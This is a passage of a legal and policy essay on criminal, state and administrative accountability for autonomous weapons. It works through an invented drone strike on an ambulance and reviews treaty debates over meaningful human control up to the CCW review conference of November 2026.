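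Filler rejects this defence in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026). He argues that any accountability gap is an institutional choice, and points out that the US Navy holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep. Armed forces could treat the approving official the same way. But the navy usually punishes the captain by relieving her of command, and convicting someone of a war crime because of the post he held is much harder to justify.

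Contracts could make the official's position clearer. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) argues that procurement agreements increasingly work as rules on the use of force, and that outsiders can't verify a company's safety claims unless they know how it trained the system and whether anyone can override the safeguards. An official who accepted such claims without asking for the evidence would struggle to argue that his process was sufficient.

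The official may have signed in peacetime, years before the war, but an act is a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict. By the time of the strike, he may have retired, and the software may have changed several times. Scharf and Bazzy warn that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system worked at the critical moment if it has changed since. A state could largely solve this by keeping every version of the software, with its test results and the name of the person who approved it. Filler cautions that such a record is only evidence, which somebody must still use to hold a person to account.

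### An ambulance after a software update

In an invented case, an army has a drone that uses a camera to find mobile missile launchers. An official approved it two years before the war. In the fourth month of fighting, a programmer at the manufacturer retrains its software to recognise a new launcher built on a boxy white truck. Testers show the new version 20 ambulances, and it mistakes none of them for a launcher. A lawyer classes the update as minor, so it gets no new legal review, and the official signs the release. A week later, a commander sends the drone over a main road, where it destroys a clearly marked ambulance and kills the driver and two patients. Investigators later find that the new version mistakes 5% of ambulances for launchers.

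The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at medical transport bearing the red cross or a similar emblem, but nobody in this case intended to do that.

#### The programmer

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Marta Bo (2024) examines when programmers could be guilty of war crimes as perpetrators. She argues that distance in time and space from the battlefield shouldn't exclude them, because they make crucial decisions about how a weapon behaves. The prosecutor would have to show that the strike would not have happened without the programmer's work. That alone isn't enough, since the same is true of the people who built the weapon's camera. The programmer must also have been able to foresee the risk, and the programmer's own job must have required preventing it.

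The programmer's responsibility therefore depends largely on how the error arose. If she left ambulances out of the training data, the fault may be hers. If another company mislabelled the pictures and she had no reason to suspect it, Bo would not normally hold her responsible. If the enemy altered the ambulance's appearance to fool the camera, her responsibility would depend on whether she could have foreseen the trick and protected the software against it.

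The prosecutor would also have to prove the programmer's state of mind, and most cases would probably fail on this point. Bo writes that negligence cannot make someone guilty of a war crime in these cases. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, might be enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for indiscriminate attacks, but lawyers still dispute whether it suffices under the Rome Statute. If the programmer saw test images in which the software had labelled ambulances as launchers and released the update anyway, there would be a serious case against her. If she never thought about ambulances, her carelessness would probably not make her guilty of a war crime.

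The update's timing helps the prosecutor because the programmer worked on it during the war. Bo suggests that a programmer's control may continue after the work is finished, when its effects appear in the weapon's behaviour. That argument could also help connect peacetime programming to a later war.

Bo compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, where prosecutors have tended to pursue the user. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Accident investigators blamed both the company and the safety driver, but prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the criminal investigation of Uber. An army might likewise find it easier to blame the commander than a company whose software it still needs. Bo's chapter does not cover liability for aiding and assisting, which might suit a programmer better. The Asser Institute's *In or out of control?* adds that she often considers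 civil, product, state or corporate liability a better fit.

Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake want to remove the problem of intent through strict liability, under which contributing to the system that caused the crime would be enough. They rely on a broad form of "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal used to convict members of a group for crimes that other members committed. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this form required the crime to be reasonably foreseeable. The tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply the broad form, and the International Criminal Court never has. Scharf and Bazzy are surely right that it is a weak basis for convicting a programmer who had no idea of the danger.

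#### The reviewing lawyer

The lawyer made an important mistake when she classed the update as minor, but under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is guilty only if she acts for the purpose of facilitating it. A lawyer who misjudges an update has no such purpose. The prosecutor would need evidence of that purpose, such as proof that she hid a known defect so that the army could attack ambulances.

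Corn's proposal would not make her liable either, because he places the duty on decision-makers. This lets lawyers give honest advice without fear of prison. But it also gives the official a convenient defence, since he can point to the lawyer's opinion and she isn't liable for it. To close this gap, courts would have to ask whether the official had good reason to rely on the opinion. For example, he would have little reason to rely on a one-page note that never mentioned ambulances.

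#### The approving official

Under the present law, the prosecutor would have to show that the official had effective control over someone who committed a crime, but the official had no such control and nobody committed a crime. Under Corn's proposal, she would have to prove that the strike violated LOAC and that the approval process was insufficient. The test record would be her best evidence. Suppose the army's own standard called for 299 trials without an error, enough to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Twenty such trials would rule out only error rates above about 14%.

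The official might reply that more testing would have made no difference. Whether he is right depends on how often the software makes the mistake:

| True rate of mistaking ambulances for launchers | Chance that 20 trials expose it | Chance that 299 trials expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |

At the 5% rate in this case, the full test would almost certainly have revealed the problem, so the reply fails. If the true rate were 0.1%, the software would probably have passed the full test, and the ambulance would have been in the same danger. Corn does not say whether the official would still be guilty. His wording requires a violation and an inadequate process, but no causal link between them. Article 28 requires that link for commanders, and it would be odd to treat an official more harshly than a general.

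The official would also have a much stronger defense if he had never seen the update. Many armies might let a contractor release minor changes without a senior signature. The prosecutor would then have to argue that the original process was inadequate because it allowed this. That argument is reasonable, but a court would have to judge a whole system of approvals rather than a single decision.

#### The launching commander

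The commander intended to destroy a missile launcher. Scharf and Bazzy treat a similar case as a possible mistake of fact, in which guilt depends on whether the person's reliance on the machine was reasonable. If the army told her that the update was routine and the drone reliable, her reliance was probably reasonable. It was unreasonable if the release notes warned that nobody had tested the new version on roads with civilian traffic. If an operator had been watching, he might also have been liable for failing to stop the attack. Bo expects such failures to be among the most common situations with supervised weapons, according to the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*.

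In *Command Responsibility* (2021), US Army lawyer Matthew Miller proposes defining "meaningful human control" as the control that responsible command requires. Under this definition, a weapon must be designed so that commanders can understand what it can and can't do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate the cause if it does something unexpected. Miller doesn't require commanders to approve each shot, because they have never controlled every shot their soldiers fire.

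Under Miller's approach, the commander may not be guilty of the first strike on an ambulance if nobody could have foreseen it. He compares such a strike to a satellite-guided bomb going astray because of an unexpected fault. But she must then report the strike, and someone with enough expertise must investigate. If she keeps using the drone on busy roads without waiting for the findings, a second such strike would be foreseeable and she could face prosecution. Senior commanders can be responsible too, for example if they gave her an inaccurate account of the drone's reliability.

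Miller's approach suits present weapons better than Corn's because it relies on choices that commanders still make and needs little new law. Its weak point is the claim that a failure is unforeseeable only once. Each software update can introduce a new error, which the commander could describe as a first occurrence. The claim also assumes that when one unit has an accident, every other unit with the same drone learns of it. Miller accepts that if investigators can't work out why a neural network made the mistake, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

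#### The state

A claim against the state doesn't require proof that anyone had a guilty mind. The state's own forces launched the drone, so the strike is the state's act even though a private company wrote the software. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The claimant still has to prove a violation, and the 20 trials would help here too, as evidence that the state did not take feasible precautions.

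Rebecca Crootof wants to build on this with what she calls "war torts". Tort law makes people pay for harm they caused carelessly, and sometimes for harm they caused without fault. She argues that states are better placed than individuals to compensate victims and correct the weapon. Dickinson finds the idea promising but isn't sure what it adds, since states are already responsible for violations that are not crimes.

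Dickinson's more serious objection is that there are few places to bring a claim. Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, its jurisdiction is limited, and governments are often reluctant to start a case. The patients' families could try the attacking state's own courts, but the government and its contractors might have immunity. So although state responsibility has the least demanding standard of proof in the ambulance case, the families may have no court that can hear their claim.

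### Discipline without a criminal trial

Dickinson thinks the debate has neglected a more ordinary response, which she calls administrative accountability. Under this approach, an army or ministry investigates what happened, disciplines people for mistakes that are not crimes, and changes its procedures. Penalties can include reprimands, lost pay, demotion and removal from command.

Her main example is the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. The gunship's crew had taken off early, without the list of protected sites. Their video link failed, and enemy fire had forced a manoeuvre that put their targeting system out of alignment. Troops on the ground confirmed the target although they could not see it. Senior officers had both the protected list and the coordinates of the building but did not realise the two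 matched.

The military's investigation found that some personnel had violated LOAC but concluded that the attack was unintentional and therefore not a war crime. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties, and nobody faced criminal charges. The defence secretary also ordered reviews of training, rules of engagement and command systems. The attack did not involve an autonomous weapon, but as in the ambulance case, several people made mistakes and none of them meant to hit a protected target.

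The procedure could reach almost everyone in that case. The army could reprimand the lawyer, retrain the commander and require 299 trials for every update. It couldn't demote a programmer who works for a private company, though it could end the contract. Treaty law also gives this approach some support. Dickinson notes that Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent and report all breaches, not only war crimes, and that it mentions disciplinary as well as criminal action.

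Human rights groups argued for prosecutions over Kunduz. The military lawyer Eugene Fidell criticised the process more than the penalties. He objected that the Pentagon had investigated itself behind closed doors when it could have held a partly public court of inquiry. He also wanted someone outside the chain of command to decide whether to prosecute. Dickinson accepts that such investigations depend heavily on the judgment of the officials who run them, and that their independence is sometimes doubtful.

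The volume of strikes could also overwhelm investigators. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits AI tools with producing roughly 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war with Iran. If forces attacked all of them and 1% were mistakes, investigators would have ten strikes to examine every day, whereas the American inquiry into the bombing of the school in Minab covered only one.

Procurement responsibility, which Corn wrote as a rule of criminal law, would work better as a disciplinary rule. A ministry could dismiss the official for releasing the update after 20 trials without proving that he commanded anyone, that the drone committed a crime, or that a longer test would have saved the ambulance. Dismissal is milder than prison, though the fear of losing a career might still make officials cautious. But his superiors would decide whether to dismiss him, and they may have demanded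 the update quickly. Fidell's demand for outside decision-makers is therefore even more important for procurement than it was for Kunduz.

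## Are these safeguards enough, or should the law require human control?

Many governments and campaigners would still want a new treaty even if an army adopted every safeguard described so far, because they think people must keep control over the use of force. They would want one even if the army's radar-hunting drone had a narrow task, had passed honest tests and a legal review, and searched only open country for two hours at a time. Corn thinks the existing rules are enough if states apply them strictly. Russia and the United States also defend the existing rules, but they don't ask for the same strictness.

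Autonomous weapons are already killing people. About two years ago, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants, according to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). A Ukrainian drone maker said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The attack was probably the first in which autonomous drones killed anyone, though analysts still disagree about an earlier case in Libya.

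### What each side wants

Corn argues from the purpose of LOAC, which is to let armies fight while sparing civilians as far as possible. He sees no good reason to forbid a weapon that does this at least as reliably as a well-trained soldier, if the state can prove it. Schmitt and Thurnher add that a ban would harm civilians whenever the autonomous weapon was the most accurate one available.

Russia draws a similar conclusion but does not accept Corn's condition that there be proof before the weapons are fielded. At a meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions and said the weapons could greatly reduce harm.

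Human Rights Watch made the best-known case on the other side in *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. In one example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier can understand her fear and the children's game, so he holds his fire, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. The report argued that soldiers often have to read people's intentions to tell civilians from fighters, and that no programmer could reproduce the human judgment that proportionality requires. Human Rights Watch still wants a treaty, and its *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the need for meaningful human control "urgent".

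The ICRC's proposal falls between these two positions. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the UN want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user can't predict.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would also restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, purpose or use, and they can lose that status before the weapon strikes. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

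The ICRC gives mostly practical reasons there for the ban on targeting people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering fighters. It also fears that armed groups would get hold of the weapons and that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

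These rules would probably allow the radar-hunting drone. Its targets are military by nature, its target profile doesn't represent people, and its commander can limit its effects by choosing the area and the hours. But the rules would prohibit the machine in Corn's example, which fights soldiers in a populated area, however well it did in tests. They would also prohibit an autonomous weapon from attacking a bridge that the enemy was about to cross. Corn would allow all three if they met his standard. He and the ICRC disagree mainly about weapons that target people and about targets that are only temporarily military.

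The ICRC and Corn would probably disagree about the attack near Bakhmut. If the drones were targeting people, the ICRC's rule would prohibit them even if everyone in the field was a Russian soldier. Corn would ask what evidence the army had before launch that the drones could recognise a surrendering soldier.

### Does distinction require a ban on all of them?

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review) that the duty of distinction cannot support a blanket ban on autonomous weapons, because compliance depends on the combination of weapon, targets and surroundings. People can comply, for example, when they use a ship's gun at sea or an anti-tank weapon away from building sites.

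This argument is sound, and one counterexample disproves a claim about every autonomous weapon. But the argument is compatible with banning particular kinds, such as weapons that identify fighters by their clothes and behaviour, whose mistakes are harder to foresee.

Few of the governments that want a treaty still propose a blanket ban. A joint paper that some of them submitted to the United Nations (2025) describes a "two-tier" approach as widely supported. This approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. China has its own version, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. China would prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement, but would negotiate a treaty only "when the conditions are mature".

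JURIST reports that the UN secretary-general has gone further, calling autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and calling for a global ban. Wood's argument about distinction doesn't answer that objection, because a weapon that hits only lawful targets can still be morally repugnant.

### Does the law govern results or decisions?

Both sides agree that the law binds people, not machines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states this explicitly. The two sides disagree about what the law requires people to do.

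Corn thinks a commander can fulfil her duties by launching a weapon she reasonably expects to produce lawful results. His opponents think she breaches those duties if she leaves certain judgments to a machine, even if the results are lawful.

Compliance with the treaty depends on more than results, because a commander who shells a village without verifying the target breaches Article 57 even if she happens to hit only an ammunition depot.

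This doesn't show that a person must approve every strike, because Article 57 doesn't specify how close to impact the decision must be, or how many targets one decision may cover. The commander of the radar-hunting drone also makes a decision when she studies the area, chooses two types of radar and sets a time limit. The law is unsettled on whether that decision can cover a radar she has never seen and whose location she doesn't yet know.

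The ICRC worries most about decisions as general as this. It warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit. An artillery officer often doesn't know who is in the trench she shells either, but she knows which trench it is and when the shells will land. If she hears that the enemy has left and villagers are sheltering there, she knows which attack to cancel. The drone's commander may not know whether a similar warning about a farmhouse affects her mission.

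This difference is real, but it is one of degree. A drone that searches one square kilometre for five minutes is much like artillery in this respect, while one that searches a province for a week is not.

### Could a machine ever weigh proportionality?

Human Rights Watch made two claims in 2012, and they have not held up equally well. The technical claim was that machines can't understand a scene well enough. An AI model that can describe what people in a photograph are doing may well recognise that two children are playing. It could still fail in smoke, at dusk, or when it has half a second to decide, and Amodei's objection in 2026 was about this kind of unreliability. But states would have to reconsider a treaty based only on the technical claim every time the machines improved.

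The other claim is that the law relies on a person to judge whether civilian harm is excessive. Suppose destroying a command post would kill five civilians. Reasonable commanders may disagree about whether those deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law tolerates this disagreement because a person has weighed the two and can justify the decision.

Suppose developers trained a machine on the past decisions of experienced commanders, and in 98 cases out of 100 its answer fell within the range that a panel of such commanders would give. Corn could argue that few human commanders would do better. A critic could accept the figure and still object that the machine only predicts what commanders would decide, so nobody has decided whether the particular people in an attack may die. Better software would not change that. The objection matters legally only if the law requires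 a human decision, so this dispute largely repeats the previous one.

Corn's side can also avoid the problem for now by leaving the judgment to people, who limit in advance how much civilian harm a weapon may cause. If the limit is zero in open country, the machine doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In a town during a fast-moving battle, a limit may be wrong within hours of being set, which makes Human Rights Watch's objection much harder to answer.

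### Which humans are the critics imagining?

In a 2023 article, Kevin Jon Heller argues that many of these objections assume an idealized human soldier who perceives the battlefield accurately, reasons well, is unaffected by fear or anger, and does what he intended to do. Psychological research on people under stress suggests that no such soldiers exist.

His argument weakens the example of the mother and the toy guns. The soldier in that example understands her at once, but a frightened 19-year-old who lost a friend that morning might shoot. Without figures on how often soldiers misjudge such cases, nobody can say whether the machine is worse.

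In her 2025 reply, Marta Bo rejects setting humans against machines, because people shape what the machine does at every stage. If she is right, the machine moves some of the biases that Heller describes from a frightened soldier to a tired analyst labelling pictures, rather than removing them. The analyst has more time and a colleague can check the work, but a wrong label can affect every drone that runs the software.

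Neither article settles whether the law should require human control, but together they indicate what kind of control would help. Heller's evidence counts against a treaty requiring an operator to approve every attack within seconds, because the operator would be under the same stress as a soldier. His evidence is compatible with requiring careful human decisions before launch, which he wants.

### The restraint that nobody ordered

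Shany and Shereshevsky worry in *Programmed to Obey* that even a machine that followed the law perfectly could make war harsher, because it would lack the compassion that leads some soldiers to spare lawful targets.

A machine could wrongly kill fewer civilians than soldiers do and still kill more people overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers meet 200 enemy fighters and 800 civilians. They wrongly kill 2% of the civilians (16) and spare 10% of the fighters (20) out of pity, so 196 people die. A machine that wrongly kills only 1% of the civilians (8) but spares no fighters would kill 208.

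| Invented figures | Civilians killed | Fighters killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 16 | 180 | 196 |
| Machine | 8 | 200 | 208 |

The machine halves the number of wrongful deaths, saving eight civilians, yet 12 more people die overall because it kills fighters whom soldiers would have spared. The total rises only if soldiers would have spared more than eight of the 200 fighters, or 4%. Nobody knows the real percentage. Heller thinks soldiers seldom have the opportunity to show mercy, and in long-range fighting he is probably right.

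The total also counts every death equally, which many people would reject. If a soldier spares a fighter, that fighter may kill someone the next day, whereas the law protects civilians because they are not fighting.

Programmers can build some restraint into autonomous weapons, such as a limit of zero civilian deaths, but not mercy that nobody thought of beforehand. Replacing soldiers with these weapons would also remove cruelty that nobody ordered, such as the massacre Robert Bales committed. For an army that mostly obeys the law, it is unclear whether more mercy or more cruelty would be lost.

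The argument is stronger when a government wants to commit atrocities. Some soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that needs thousands of them to obey has to worry about refusals. Developers could program a machine not to fire on a crowd, but a government that controls the software could remove that prohibition.

### Does dignity forbid delegation?

Some opponents would object even if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians and showed as much mercy as soldiers do. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office said in August 2026 that "some decisions must forever remain with the human being", above all the decision to take a life (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

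On this view, the wrong lies in how the person dies. A criminal defendant might object to being sentenced by a computer program, even if its sentences were more accurate than a judge's, because no human had listened to him. Similarly, someone killed by an autonomous weapon dies without anyone having considered whether he, in particular, should be killed.

Soldiers rarely consider each person they kill, which is a difficulty for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away doesn't think about each man in it. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner has at least decided to attack that trench. But then they are asking only for a human decision about the attack, a weaker demand that a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a small area might satisfy.

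Another difficulty is that the civilians who would otherwise die have dignity too. In the invented example, eight of them live because the army used the machine. Anyone who holds that dignity forbids delegation whatever the results must accept that those eight would die. A more moderate view treats dignity as one reason against these weapons, which saving enough lives could outweigh. That view is easier to defend, but it doesn't support an absolute ban.

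The argument also fits less well than it first seems to when a weapon targets equipment. The treaty language that the ICRC proposed would prohibit weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. It would not cover a drone that reacts to a radar, even if the strike could kill the radar's crew. But if the wrong is dying without a human decision, the crew suffer it just as an infantryman would. Their deaths may differ in that no software classified them as targets, but that difference would matter little to them.

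LOAC has one rule, the Martens clause, that might turn such moral concerns into law. Under it, people remain protected by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The experts' draft of December 2025 repeats the clause, but lawyers disagree about whether it can prohibit a weapon by itself. A state that wants to protect dignity would do better to propose a specific rule, as the ICRC has done.

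### What would "meaningful human control" require?

Many of these concerns underlie the demand for meaningful human control. Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, has long promoted the phrase. In its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the group argues that states must not permit any weapon that lacks such control. It also supports counting a weapon as autonomous even if a person gives it nominal input after activation, such as pressing a button without thinking.

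The standard also includes knowledge. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), by an international coalition of campaign groups, says that a key component of meaningful human control is the user's understanding of how a weapon works. It adds that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without that control. Cook's test and Miller's definition add more detail, but neither has become law.

Negotiators have mostly used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 several states pressed for binding language requiring it throughout a weapon's life, and that views were sharply divided. American policy uses only the word "judgment". The difference could matter because a commander can finish exercising judgment before launch, while "control" suggests she can still affect what happens afterward.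 Horowitz's missile, which nobody can overrule in flight, fits the American wording more easily.

Even the word "control" commits a state to very little if the state may interpret it alone. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important for compliance with the law, but that each state should choose its form, according to the United Nations transcript. On the last day of the experts' talks, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment in the talks' final report created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. A government could accept the phrase on these terms without changing anything about its weapons, so the standard depends on the specific measures that come with it.

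### The safeguards in the experts' draft

The experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026 they worked on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Their draft of December 18, 2025, the GGE on LAWS rolling text, contains most of the safeguards discussed so far. It uses "should" for many of them, so adopting it might not have made them obligatory.

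| Safeguard in the December 2025 draft | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Legal review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon | Corn's legal review |
| Another review after changes that significantly affect targeting or the weapon's effects | Corn's legal review |
| Testing, including realistic simulations of use | Corn's compliance standards |
| Measures against bias in the data | Corn's compliance standards |
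| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with LOAC, with a small exception for training and countermeasures | Corn's compliance standards |
| No use unless people can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Corn's task and purpose, then commander control |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Commander control, or Corn's task and purpose if set before design |
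| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | Commander control |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person, including through learning in the field | Corn's compliance standards and commander control |
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | Commander control |
| Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both | Operator control for deactivation by a person; Corn's compliance standards for automatic mechanisms |
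| Understandable controls, and measures against automation bias | Operator control, supported by Corn's compliance standards |
| Guidance and training | Commander and operator control |
| Investigation and reporting of possible violations | Commander control after an attack |

Two of Corn's enablers have clear counterparts in the draft, but the third, a precise statement of task and purpose before design begins, does not. The draft does require people to understand how the weapon will perform in its "expected use", which somebody must first have defined. A treaty could close this gap with one sentence requiring a written statement of task and purpose.

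The draft also supports Corn's emphasis on procurement. A note for a SIPRI briefing, listed by the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase when states specify how people and machines will interact, review the weapon's legality and seek assurance that it works. But the draft, like Corn, leaves his hardest question unanswered, because it requires testing without specifying how much confidence the tests must provide.

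Most of the measures for human control are the commander's responsibility before launch. The deactivation clause doesn't necessarily require an operator, since a state could choose a self-destruct mechanism instead. The radar-hunting drone could therefore comply without a radio link, as long as its commander set narrow limits. "Human control" in this draft is much closer to Corn's scheme than to having a person watch every attack.

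### What the September report removed

The ICRC welcomed the draft report of July 2026 as a strong enough basis for negotiations, but it wanted to add a ban on targeting people and restore a rule restricting the weapons to military objectives by nature.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, cut more text in the last week of talks. On September 3 he explained that he had removed a paragraph on which delegations could not agree (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. In its reply, Austria identified the deleted paragraph as the one on manufacturing.

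The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of the session. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. It no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only LOAC, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

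Campaigners for human control criticized these cuts most loudly, but Corn's supporters have as much reason to regret them, because his scheme depends on decisions made during design and on proof that a weapon is reliable. If a state removes both subjects from the text while arguing that existing law is sufficient, its argument becomes harder to believe.

The experts did make progress on what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Much as in the Pentagon's definition, people have chosen the target if they choose a particular formation of tanks, but not if they choose only a class of objects. So the same difficulty arises if the formation scatters before the drones arrive.

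### What states decided in November 2026

Human Rights Watch reports that 76 states, including 70 CCW members, supported negotiations on a binding treaty by September. Those 70 made up about 55% of the CCW's membership. But the CCW works by consensus, so one member can block a decision that all the others support.

The members met for their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from November 16. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions.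 By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and that mention was gone. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but other reports agree on the result.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, according to JURIST. States will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. The United States had preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that LOAC already covers the technology.

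Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count than September's 76, though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The rise may therefore partly reflect a looser definition of support.

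The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear mandate for negotiations. Both assessments are reasonable. The group must now produce an instrument, whereas before it only had to formulate elements of one. But states have not agreed that the instrument will ban anything, and the agreed text still omits the ICRC's two proposed limits, on targeting people and on targeting objects that are only temporarily military.

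Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They would not need Russian or American consent, so they could include the ban on targeting people. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the mine ban.
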